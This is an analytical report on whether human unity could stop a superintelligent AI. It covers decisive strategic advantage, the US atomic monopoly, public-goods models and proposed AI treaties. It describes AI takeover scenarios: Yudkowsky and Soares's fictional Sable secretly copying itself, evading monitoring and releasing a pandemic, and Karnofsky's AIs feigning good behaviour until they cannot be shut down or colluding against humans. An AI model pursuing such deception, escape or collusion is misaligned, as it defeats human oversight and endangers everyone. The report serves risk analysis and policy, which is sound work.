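# Whether human unity would make a difference against a superintelligence with a decisive advantage

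## Superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

Researchers who study AI risk often discuss a takeover, in which an AI system becomes far more capable than people, pursues goals that people would reject, and gains control of the world. Some hold that human cooperation would make no difference by then, because an AI strong enough to win would defeat a united humanity as surely as one split into rival states. Others reply that no AI starts out that strong, and that people acting together could stop it while it is still gaining power. Much of the dispute depends on the meaning of "superintelligence" and "decisive strategic advantage", both of which writers use in more than one sense.

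### Misaligned AI and takeoff

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and humanity at large did not intend and would reject. The usual account of how one could arise starts with how companies build AI. Engineers set up a network of billions of numbers and run an automatic procedure that adjusts them until the system does well on its training tasks, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Because the procedure selects for results, it can produce a system whose goal merely happened to yield good results in training, and nobody can yet identify that goal by inspecting the numbers.

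*The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, gives the standard argument for why such a system would seek power. An AI that is good at long projects has to keep steering towards an outcome when something gets in the way. The chess program Stockfish already does this on the board, switching to another plan when one is blocked, though it has no feelings about winning. For an AI with a long-term goal in the real world, people who might switch it off or change its goal are obstacles in the same sense, while money, computers and influence help with almost any goal. The argument assumes that the AI is competent and has a goal that conflicts with what people want, but not that it has malice or a survival instinct.

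Not everyone accepts that training will go wrong in this way. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that engineers can pause training, test the system and change course, unlike natural selection, to which pessimists often compare training. But the question of whether unity would help concerns cases where such correction has failed, so the rest of the argument assumes a misaligned AI.

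Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one lasts years, though writers draw the boundary differently. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, counts hours to weeks as fast and months to years as slow. In a fast takeoff, AI systems would do the research that improves AI systems, so each improvement would speed up the next until some friction slowed growth. Researchers disagree about how long takeoff would last. Its speed matters here because it affects how far ahead the leader gets. Pimpale argues that in a fast takeoff, the first project could reach technologies that would otherwise be decades away while its rivals made almost no progress. In a slow takeoff, several projects advance together, so a commanding lead is less likely.

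### Two meanings of superintelligence

Older definitions compare the AI with individual people. In 1997 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". *Superintelligence*, an online encyclopedia entry (TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala), still uses that phrase as the definition. An AI could meet that standard and still lose to a large company or an army, because organisations can do many things that their cleverest member could not do alone.

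In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define artificial superintelligence as AI that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. To illustrate the scale, they describe tens of thousands of experts, about as many as in a whole research field or a large corporation, working together on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The AI would reliably do better than this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

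An AI that does better research than any single field might or might not defeat humanity as a whole in a conflict, where factories and soldiers count as well as ideas. Humanity has more than eight billion people and today's technology, including its own AI systems, and it works on many problems at once. Genewein and colleagues add that even an AI far beyond human level would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", because physical limits and the difficulty of some computations would constrain it too.

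Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two leading figures at MIRI, go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for general readers. Their concern, as Kraus quotes it, is an AI "smarter than humanity collectively", one that surpasses human ability to invent technologies and "to plan and strategize and plot". Accepting that premise largely settles whether unity would help. If all of humanity, pooling everything it knows, would still plan worse than the AI, then bringing people together cannot close the gap in planning. Unity could help only in other ways, such as through control of power stations or of the machines that make chips. Such control could still matter. Kraus's main objection to the book's takeover story is that intelligence is not the same as power, and that an AI's success in getting past each obstacle is far from guaranteed.

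The formal definitions in the same book, which an online *Book Review* reproduces at length, are weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares apply the term once an AI "exceeds every human at almost every mental task", and later describe a mind much more capable than "any human" at nearly every kind of prediction and steering. Both definitions compare the AI with individual people. Showing that such an AI would also be more capable than all people together requires a further argument, for instance from its speed or the number of copies it can run. MIRI's own definition leaves a similar gap. It describes a superintelligence as substantially surpassing "humans" in all capacities, including military ones. If "humans" means humanity as a whole, the definition already assumes that the AI would win a war against humanity.

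Superintelligence is best defined here as an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. If it also had to exceed humanity's collective ability, the question of whether unity could make a difference would be settled by definition. The claim that a superintelligence also exceeds large organisations, or humanity as a whole, therefore needs a separate argument.

### Ruling the world and wrecking it

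Bostrom introduced the term decisive strategic advantage in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, quotes the definition as a level of "technological and other advantages" that suffices for "complete world domination". These other advantages can include money, allies, a good hiding place or the trust of a government, as well as intelligence. Bostrom tied the idea to what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Pimpale gives a version that is easier to check, in which an actor has a decisive advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own while it keeps developing.

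Sotala's own term, "major strategic advantage", refers to a lower level of advantage that is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, which Sotala takes to mean serious damage on a global scale and ten million deaths or more. This doesn't require superhuman ability. Whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could already start a third world war, but would have no prospect of ruling the world afterwards.

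Domination is harder than destruction because a destroyer has to succeed only once and need not survive retaliation, while a ruler has to survive it, keep enough of the economy running to stay strong, and put down every later challenge for as long as the rule lasts. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests that domination may require safety from all existing and future attacks. Pimpale examines what this means against states with nuclear weapons. Deterrence holds as long as the victim's leaders are able and willing to strike back, some of their weapons survive the first strike, and the retaliation hurts the attacker in a way it cares about. A decisive advantage has to break at least one of these conditions.

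The two thresholds are closer together for some attackers. Pimpale's example is an engineered disease that kills 99 per cent of people. It gives a democratic government no advantage, because such a government could never use it, but a terrorist group might accept the result. The case is even simpler for a misaligned AI that could run its own power plants and factories, since killing everyone would leave it in charge. An AI that still depended on human workers would lose its supplies if it killed them.

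People also cannot count on an AI to wait until it is sure of winning. Sotala describes two AIs that could each gain a decisive advantage if they prepared long enough. The longer one prepares, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has reason to act early, even with poor odds. The result might be a failed takeover that kills hundreds of millions of people. An AI with a major advantage is dangerous even if it is unlikely to gain a decisive one.

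### Advantage over whom?

An advantage is relative to an opponent, so the same AI can have a decisive advantage over a badly prepared world but not over a well prepared one. The EA Forum entry notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Sotala gives a biological example, in which the skill an attacker needs depends on how good the world's defences against disease are.

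Whether an AI could defeat its opponents depends on how they are organised as well as how well they are equipped. It might be strong enough to defeat any single state that stood alone, all states fighting separately, or all states acting together. States fighting separately would each have their own plans and secrets, and some might hope that the AI would ruin a rival first. If the AI can defeat one isolated state but not many at once, even uncoordinated resistance may be enough to stop it. If it can defeat all states acting together, unity will not save them. Unity decides the outcome when the AI can defeat all the states fighting separately but not together.

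By rough arithmetic, the productivity gain a project would need depends heavily on which opponent it faces. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), part of a reading group on Bostrom's book, participants considered a project with a budget of a billion dollars. They started from the figure that it would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant objected that the project would only need to beat the armies, not match the whole economy. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that a 1,000-fold gain would still leave it smaller than the world's militaries, and that a firm growing so rich would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start seizing everyone else's. His reply treats the militaries as a single opponent, and a far smaller gain would be enough against the army of one middling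 country. Christiano also allowed that a very fast jump in capability could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise.

An AI may not need to be superintelligent to reach the highest of the three levels. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with only human-level ability might do so by coming to rival humanity in numbers and resources. The argument that a united humanity would lose needs more discussion than a definition allows.

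### The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Writers on the subject often use the American monopoly on atomic bombs as a historical test. It lasted from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet explosion on 29 August 1949, according to the dates in Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* makes the boldest claim about this period, that Washington had the opportunity to use its monopoly to become an unchallengeable world government. Whether it had that opportunity is an open question.

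The United States had very few bombs for most of the period. The US Department of Energy (1993) lists a stockpile of 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. American planners allowed for the possibility of facing several enemies at once. Weeks after the war, Norstad (1945), a general in the army's air forces, circulated a study of how many bombs the country would need if it had to fight any other power "or combination of powers".

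*Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, 1949) was the first systematic attempt to estimate whether an atomic attack would decide a war with the Soviet Union. A committee of officers under Harmon, an air force general, examined a plan to hit 70 Soviet target areas in about thirty days. They told the Joint Chiefs of Staff that even if every planned bomb reached its target, Soviet industry would lose 30 to 40 per cent of its capacity, and not permanently. As many as 2.7 million people would die. The Soviet government would not surrender or lose control of the country, and its armies could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, though fuel shortages would weaken them later. The committee expected that, for most of the population, the bombing would confirm Soviet propaganda about foreign powers, unify people and make them more willing to fight.

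By this estimate, the United States lacked a decisive advantage over one rival, let alone over a coalition. The expected deaths from the bombing fall short of Sotala's ten million, though the war that followed might well have exceeded that number. But the Joint Chiefs regarded the psychological findings as informed opinion on a controversial matter, and the committee judged only the opening attack, when the stockpile was growing fast enough to support a longer campaign. A commenter in the online discussion *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* thinks that the United States probably did have a decisive advantage, could have kept the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and chose not to press it. Unwillingness was certainly one reason it held back. Pimpale recounts that senior officers argued for a preventive war and that Eisenhower recoiled from the number of dead. But the commenter offers no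 estimate to compare with Harmon's, and asks to hear from someone who knows the history better.

A superintelligence could have a much larger lead than the United States had during its nuclear monopoly. The atomic bomb was one new generation of weapons, and the first five nuclear powers tested theirs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. Shulman (2011) argues that in a fast takeoff a lead of a few months could amount to many generations of technology, and that a gap of that size is far more likely to let the leader disarm its rivals safely than a lead of one generation. The monopoly is therefore good evidence that one revolutionary weapon may not be enough for a decisive advantage, but it is little evidence about the effect of ten such weapons at once.

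They also expose an ambiguity in Bostrom's definition. It makes world domination the test but does not specify how the world would respond, so a claim that a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage could mean an advantage against a united humanity or only against a divided one. If "decisive" means sufficient against every response humanity could still make, including a common defence, then by definition unity cannot help against an AI with a decisive advantage. The only real disagreement is then about whether and when an AI would gain one. If "decisive" instead means sufficient against the world as the AI finds it, with its rivalries and secrets, then an AI could have a decisive advantage and lose it if the major powers agreed to act together.

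## What it would mean for humanity to be united

Whether the major powers could unite against an AI depends on what they would have to do together. The claim in Cold Takes that AI could defeat "the combined forces of the entire world" concerns military unity once an attack has begun. It does not cover what the same countries could have done a year earlier, such as denying the AI the computers it ran on.

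In the rest of this report, humanity is united if its main powers share information about the threat, give the AI no resources or other help, pool their military and technical force, and quickly agree on a common plan and act on it. The world could manage some of these and fail at others.

### Four kinds of unity

Sharing information means that whoever notices a dangerous AI tells the others what it can do and where it is running. One observer can be enough, if they are in the right place. Signs of trouble would probably appear first at the company that trained the AI or on machines the AI had broken into, so the participants who matter are the few states and firms with the most advanced AI and the owners of large data centres. Ordinary people hardly need to take part, except for employees willing to report what they see. Even governments that share everything may disagree about what it means.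 Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rival states are likely to reach different conclusions about how it affects the balance of power.

How many people must take part in withholding a resource from an AI depends on the resource. A few companies and the governments that regulate them could cut off the supply of new AI chips, because Nvidia designs most of them and TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML builds, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed treaty. The chips already in use are far more widely spread. Companies can turn off individual servers, but a strong AI system runs across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) puts it. Every state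 with large data centres would have to join in. Money and labour are harder still to withhold, because an AI could hire anyone willing to take the job, and a complete boycott would need nearly every person on Earth. But a partial boycott works as long as the people outside it can't supply as much as the AI needs. For example, a few sympathisers with laptops could not run a system that needs thousands of specialised chips.

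The main powers hold most of the world's military and technical force, so a common defence could do without most small states. In some cases a single power might have enough to act alone.

But adding participants can slow down decisions that need to be quick. Suppose that three governments need nine days, six days and one day to decide. If all three must agree, they can't act until the ninth day. If any of them may act alone, the quickest can act on the first day, but it might bomb a data centre over a false alarm. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues prefer to give decisions to very few states, at first only the United States and China, because an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties have to approve each change.

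People would use AI systems for all of this work, and those systems might not belong on the human side. *Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, presents the optimistic view that many different AIs would keep one another in check, much as the branches of government do under the US constitution. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a response to the book, also discusses Yudkowsky's opposite worry that the AIs would cooperate so well that they would in effect be one AI. They might then respect checks and balances among themselves but still rule people like a government that nobody can restrain.

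A sensible rule is to count an AI on the human side only as long as it would keep serving the people who run it, even if the attacking AI offered it something better. AIs that meet this test can add a great deal to pooled force. They can also help with information, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements. Withholding help from the attacker requires AIs' cooperation as well as people's. A boycott that every human supported could still fail if an AI managing a data centre gave a misaligned AI the computing time its owners meant to withhold.

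### How separate efforts add up

How much one reluctant state matters depends on how states' efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three possibilities. Under summation, the protection everyone gets is the total of all contributions. Under the weakest-link rule it equals the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule the largest. Hirshleifer's example of a weakest link, which *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* repeats, is an island whose inhabitants build dykes against flooding. The water comes in over the lowest dyke, however high the others are. Deflecting an asteroid would be a best-shot case, since one successful missile protects everybody.

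Suppose three states contribute 9, 6 and 1 units of effort to a common defence. In the table, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are their contributions and X is the resulting level of protection.

| Rule | Formula | Protection from 9, 6 and 1 | If the third state raises its 1 to 6 | If the third state contributes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 1 | 6 | 0 |
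| Best shot | X = max(x₁, x₂, x₃) | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Raising the third state to the level of the second multiplies protection by six under the weakest-link rule, increases it by slightly less than a third under summation, and leaves it unchanged under best shot. In this sense, unity helps most when protection depends on the weakest link.

The comparison changes somewhat if the states can transfer effort to one another. Sharing the 16 units equally would raise the weakest link from 1 to 5⅓, and putting them all into one project would raise the best shot from 9 to 16. The sum would stay the same in both cases. The weakest link still gains the most in proportion, but the best shot can now improve too.

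Real defences often fall between these rules. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a correction to the original article, gives a formula for the cases between summation and weakest link, X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, in which the contributions run from smallest to largest and each has a weight w. If every weight is 1, the formula gives the sum. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, it gives the weakest link. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, the three states would get 1 + 3 + 2.25 = 6.25 units of protection. If the third state then gave up, they would still have 5.25, so the weakest member would affect the defence but could not ruin it.

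The rule also affects how willing states are to contribute. Under best shot, each state can hope that another will do the work, whereas under weakest link, a state that does less than the others lowers its own protection as well as theirs. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with participants who contributed in turn. The results strongly confirmed the theory's prediction of the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. This is encouraging for unity against an AI, because the weakest-link rule, under which full participation matters most, also gives states the least temptation to leave the work to others.

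But this encouragement has limits. In Hirshleifer's weakest-link model, each party has a maximum it would contribute however much the others did, and the lowest maximum sets the level for everyone. A government that thinks the danger is slight would stop early, and its neighbours would gain nothing by going further. Uncertainty makes things worse. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, analyse a weakest-link case in which each participant knows only its own costs, and find several possible equilibria, even the best of which is inefficient. These models also assume that every participant wants the common defence to succeed, but a host that expects to profit from helping the AI does not.

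Withholding comes closest of the four kinds of unity to a weakest link. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* gives the prevention of aircraft hijackings as an example of the same structure, and an AI looking for a host resembles a hijacker looking for the airport with the laxest checks. The comparison holds exactly only if the laxest state has enough computers to keep the AI running. Military force is closer to a sum of what each state contributes. For information, one good laboratory may be enough to discover that a model is dangerous, but if each state has to search its own data centres, the AI can hide in the state that searches worst. When a council decides by unanimous vote, the most hesitant government determines what the council can do.

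### Preventing a superintelligence and resisting one

States can unite to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence, which requires them to restrain one another and the companies within their borders. They can also unite to resist a superintelligence that already exists, but then they have to defeat an opponent that may plan better than any of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect resistance to fail. Chapter 6 of their book is titled "We'd Lose", and the online *Resources for Chapter 6* describe attempts to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs as "a dicey affair". According to short answers on the book's website, a smart AI would escape before anyone knew there was a problem, and people would not be able to exploit some critical weakness in it. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares urge the world's governments to unite.

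Someone can expect humanity to lose a fight with a superintelligence and still think people can avoid the fight. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of human extinction above 90 per cent, but that estimate applies only if governments do not respond soon and aggressively. Pessimism about resistance is also the reason to unite beforehand. If a superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else, no state gains by building one first, and even bitter rivals have an interest in making sure nobody does.

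This argument works only if leaders believe that the danger is extreme. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page on the website, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a government that sees a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies. They concede that some state might be reckless enough to gamble at those odds, though they think the real odds are far worse. Yet Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 per cent, which is much closer to the 5 per cent in that gamble than to certainty. A government that expected a united humanity to defeat a rogue superintelligence would also have less reason not to build one. But states can have reason to avoid a race without being certain of doom. Rendall and colleagues treat loss of control as a risk, alongside war and losing to a rival, and still recommend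 that the United States cooperate on safety instead of racing.

Prevention fails if even one developer builds a superintelligence, as the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* implies. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint pause by the two countries, without global enforcement, would probably gain a couple of years before the next developer caught up. A halt would therefore have to cover every country, but it would need the consent only of the main powers, which could press the rest to comply. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if the leaders of the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all regarded an attempt to build a superintelligence as a threat to their own lives, even a leader who disagreed would be unlikely to defy them.

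Scher and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team published a draft of such an agreement in November 2025. It would forbid training runs of more than a trillion trillion arithmetic operations, a limit many leading models had already exceeded, and require monitoring of runs above a hundredth of that size. States would have to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would decide unanimously, but in an emergency the head of its technical body could change key thresholds for up to thirty days. Members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with limited cyber or military attacks. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but accept that the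 political will does not yet exist.

States would not have to settle their other quarrels to unite behind a ban on superintelligence. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, Yudkowsky and Soares recall that the United States and the Soviet Union each regarded the other as a terrible threat, yet set up a direct line between their capitals and cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons. This precedent shows that enemies can work together on a single danger. However, both superpowers kept their own arsenals throughout, whereas a ban would require the two leading AI powers to give up a technology that each hopes will put it ahead.

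The two authors also do not think that states could avoid the danger by building a superintelligence together. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* compares a joint project to a team of alchemists, who can no more turn lead into gold than one alchemist can. In Hirshleifer's terms, even the best method is inadequate if all of them are. The comparison is convincing for a project that starts tomorrow, but less so for one that follows decades of research, since cooperation could also help people find a method that works. Scher and colleagues themselves list a cautious, globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for ending the halt.

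An AI that is already misaligned and dangerous but not yet superintelligent falls between the cases of prevention and resistance. Scher and colleagues want to halt development before anyone trains such a system, because afterwards governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would be more intrusive. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject waiting for a clearer sign of danger, and they explain on their website that nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. If such an AI did appear, the main powers would have to find it, cut off its resources and agree on what to do while it worked against them, but it might still be weak enough for them to defeat.

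## The argument that a united humanity would lose all the same

People who expect an AI to defeat even a united humanity are making a claim about relative size. Cooperation would add something to human strength, they think, but less than the AI's lead. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence could gain an advantage large enough to overcome all opposition.
2. Uniting would increase humanity's strength only by a limited factor.
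3. The AI's margin over a divided humanity would exceed that factor.
4. Unity would therefore not change the outcome.

Suppose humanity is three times as strong united as divided. An AI twice as strong as the divided world would beat it but lose to a united one, while an AI ten times as strong would beat both. If A is the AI's strength, H the strength of a divided humanity and u the factor that unity adds, premise 3 amounts to A/H > u. Strength is not a single number, and u varies with the kind of conflict, but the conclusion depends on some comparison of this form.

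### When the conclusion is true by definition

Premise 1 has the same ambiguity as Bostrom's definition of a decisive advantage. If "all opposition" includes opposition from a united humanity, the conclusion follows from premise 1 alone, and the argument does not establish whether such an AI will ever exist or how it would get its advantage.

If premise 1 instead refers to the opposition an AI would meet in a divided world, the conclusion depends on premises 2 and 3. Both are claims about the world, and either could be false.

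Whether premise 3 is true also depends on when the conflict begins. An AI that is ten times as strong as the divided world in its third year may have been only twice as strong in its first. If unity triples human strength, as in the example above, a united humanity would lose to the later AI but beat the earlier one. The conclusion therefore covers only conflicts that begin after the margin has passed u, and someone can accept all three premises about the later AI and still think that unity would have changed the outcome two years earlier.

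### Cavalry against a modern army

Yudkowsky and Soares make the best-known case for premises 2 and 3 in their chapter "We'd Lose". Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a review of their book, quotes their view that predicting whether a superintelligence could defeat humanity is "a very easy call", while predicting how is a hard one. They compare this to an ice cube in a glass of hot water, which anyone can predict will melt without knowing the path of each molecule. Likewise, a beginner playing the chess engine Stockfish can predict that they will lose without knowing which moves it will make.

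Their best guess is that a superintelligence would use technology that people did not know was possible, as when the Aztecs first faced guns. They also compare the conflict to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus lists their reasons for expecting such a large gap. An AI could draw on science that people have not discovered. It might think thousands of times faster than a person, because its chips switch much faster than neurons fire. It could also hold more in memory, copy itself in minutes and avoid some human errors of reasoning.

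The cavalry comparison supports both premises. Riders with sabres could not shoot down aircraft even if every cavalry regiment in Europe joined them. Unity gives the defenders more of what they already have, which hardly helps if none of it works against the attacker. Where the gap is technological and already exists, u may well be close to 1.

But a modern army has factories, fuel and trained crews behind it. A misaligned AI would start out inside the world it meant to conquer and would have to build its better weapons with that world's machines and labour. A closer comparison would be a few modern engineers stranded in 1825, who would know how a tank works but would depend on the local ironworks to build one. People could defeat the engineers by refusing to help them, which would not work against a modern army. The chapter's example of an ancient blacksmith who learns to build a refrigerator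 fits this situation better than its cavalry example. The instructions may be centuries ahead of their time, but they produce nothing if every blacksmith refuses to follow them.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a long story about a fictional AI called Sable to show how an AI might get from one position to the other. As Kraus summarises it, Sable secretly steals a copy of itself, runs it unmonitored, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It then improves itself into a true superintelligence and invents microscopic factories that can reproduce. Sable therefore does much of the damage before it has the overwhelming technology of the cavalry comparison.

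Sable also benefits greatly from human ignorance. Intelligence agencies detect its cyberattacks but blame human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI during years of plague. Kraus finds this implausible in a world with AI that capable. The story also does not test premise 3 for the early stages, because unity first requires people to share what they know about the threat, and the people in the story never do. Quirk would object that the story is only an illustration, and that finding a flaw in it does not refute the book's thesis. That is fair, since another route might work. But the easy call is about a mature superintelligence, and the early stages need a separate argument.

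### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, argues that AI systems could defeat a united humanity without any unknown technology. He assumes only that they can do what skilled people do at a computer, that there are very many of them, and that they coordinate against humanity. He asks readers to imagine a large and fast-growing population of highly skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Most governments would take that seriously even if none of these people were geniuses.

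His estimate of the numbers dates from 2022. It draws on a report by Ajeya Cotra, known as "biological anchors", which offers ways of estimating how much computing power it would take to train a human-level AI and then to run it. Karnofsky supposes that the first such system arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run a single copy for

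10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could instead run about 300 million copies for one year. Karnofsky's phrase is "several hundred million", which he puts at more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, more than 100 times the American armed forces with their reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He regards this as a starting point. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find cheaper ways to run themselves, until there were billions of them.

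More recent estimates start from the chips that manufacturers are making. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026), a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, estimates how many AI chips the industry could make from 2025 through 2027. It bases this estimate on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits chip production, and multiplies it by the number of AI agents each chip could run. One continuously running session of a model counts as one agent. With the most capable current models, these agents could work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees.

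Karnofsky's copies run without a break, so each works about 4.2 times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week. Dividing that range by 4.2 makes it comparable with his figure and gives 33 million to 167 million agents.

| Estimate | Computers counted | AI systems running at once |
|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes, 2022 | Those used to train the first human-level AI, around 2036 | About 300 million |
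| Li and Bye, most capable models | AI chips from 2025 through 2027 | About 33 to 167 million |
| Li and Bye, a cheaper model | The same chips | About 1.9 billion |

By the end of 2027, the industry could have made enough chips to run a tenth to a half as many AIs as Karnofsky imagined for 2036. With a model that needs less computing power, those chips could run six times as many as he imagined. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity itself grew 2.6-fold.

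However, Karnofsky's 300 million copies would all belong to whoever trained the system, whereas many companies and states will share the chips that Li and Bye count. Slow construction of data centres may also delay the chips' use. Today's agents are not yet the all-round workers Karnofsky had in mind, either. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to colleagues. The two leading models scored 65 per cent on average in October 2026, but in an earlier and smaller test, AI had failed every task. If abilities keep improving at this rate, a shortage of computers is unlikely to rule out Karnofsky's scenario.

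His argument supports premise 1 better than premise 3. A population of AIs that roughly matches humanity in numbers and resources has a margin close to 1, and unity helps most against an opponent of that size. Karnofsky gets from there to the defeat of the whole world by having the AI population keep growing and having AIs everywhere coordinate, including most of those that people were trying to use for defence. He concedes that if everyone could see what the AIs were attempting, people could attack or shut down the few areas that hold most of the servers and so "drastically reduce AIs' numbers". His AIs avoid this by behaving well until they control property where nobody can easily switch them off, so humanity loses in his account because it did not act earlier, when it could have won.

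### Intelligence and power

Kraus supports the objection that intelligence is not power by pointing to the obstacles in the Sable story, each of which people could make harder to pass. AI companies could guard their models better, and laboratories could do the same with dangerous biological materials. Researchers could take it as a warning when a model starts to reason in a language they can't interpret. Cheap AI models could read everything a stronger one writes or stores and look for signs of a plot. Kraus also doubts that an AI could invent revolutionary weapons quickly, even with good simulations and all existing data, especially if it were only moderately superhuman. The objection challenges premises 1 and 3, since an AI that gets stuck may never gain the advantage, or may gain a smaller one.

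The obstacles matter less the more attempts the AI gets. If a takeover needs five steps in a row and each has a 90 per cent chance of success, the plan works only 59 per cent of the time. Quirk stresses, however, that a superintelligence would have many separate routes to victory and need only one. With five independent routes, each with a 30 per cent chance, at least one succeeds 83 per cent of the time.

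But the second calculation assumes that the AI can fail four times and still try again. It might be able to in a divided world, if governments treated each failure as a single company's problem or hid it from their rivals. If the main powers shared what they learned from the first failure and shut the AI down, its chance of success would fall back to 30 per cent. An AI could get round this by trying several routes at once, or by waiting until it had a much better one. The figures are invented, but they show how unity could matter by limiting the AI's attempts, even if it didn't help humanity win battles.

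Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw the distinction more sharply in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute arguing that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and think that power, not intelligence, is what matters. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but vastly more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. They divide the path to disaster into two steps: AI systems become more capable and so gain power, and then people lose control of them. Those who fear superintelligence tend to regard the first step as unstoppable and try to make powerful AI safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable AI from gaining much power.

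They also think AI should be compared with people who use AI, which challenges premise 3. If the cavalry of 1825 had some tanks of its own, the modern army's margin would be much smaller. The weak point is the assumption that those tanks would obey the cavalry, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that they would not. The essay also leaves military AI out of its analysis, which is a large omission when applying it to a war.

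Defenders of the original argument can reply that tools and knowledge come from thinking, so a better thinker should end up with better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that much new knowledge requires experiments on people and organisations, and that societies will not let the number of such experiments grow quickly. A misaligned AI would have no reason to respect those limits, but it would still need somewhere to run its experiments and would have to wait for some results.

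Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list what an AI's effective power may depend on:

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

Here c stands for the AI's mental abilities, a for its autonomy, r for its access to resources, d for the authority that people delegate to it, k for its coordination with other systems, and η for the surrounding institutions and controls. Once an AI exists, uniting against it does little to reduce its mental abilities. But people acting together could restrict its access to resources, withdraw the authority they delegated to it, and strengthen the institutions and controls around it.

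Whether that would be enough depends on F, whose form Sienicki and Sienicki deliberately leave open. If the factors multiply, an AI with no computers and no helpers has no power, however brilliant it is. If a high c lets an AI obtain resources that people are trying to withhold, by persuading them or breaking into their systems, restricting r only delays it. Much of the disagreement between Kraus and "We'd Lose" is about which of these is closer to the truth.

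### Whether a stronger AI would fight

An AI that could win a war might still prefer a bargain. Wars destroy things that both sides could use, and even a strong attacker runs some risk of losing. An AI might become very rich by trading with people under existing laws, and if people were too weak to threaten it, it would have little to gain by defeating them. Quirk, who accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, is less sure that it would choose to. This objection rejects the argument's assumption that an AI with a winning advantage would use it, but does not dispute any of the three premises.

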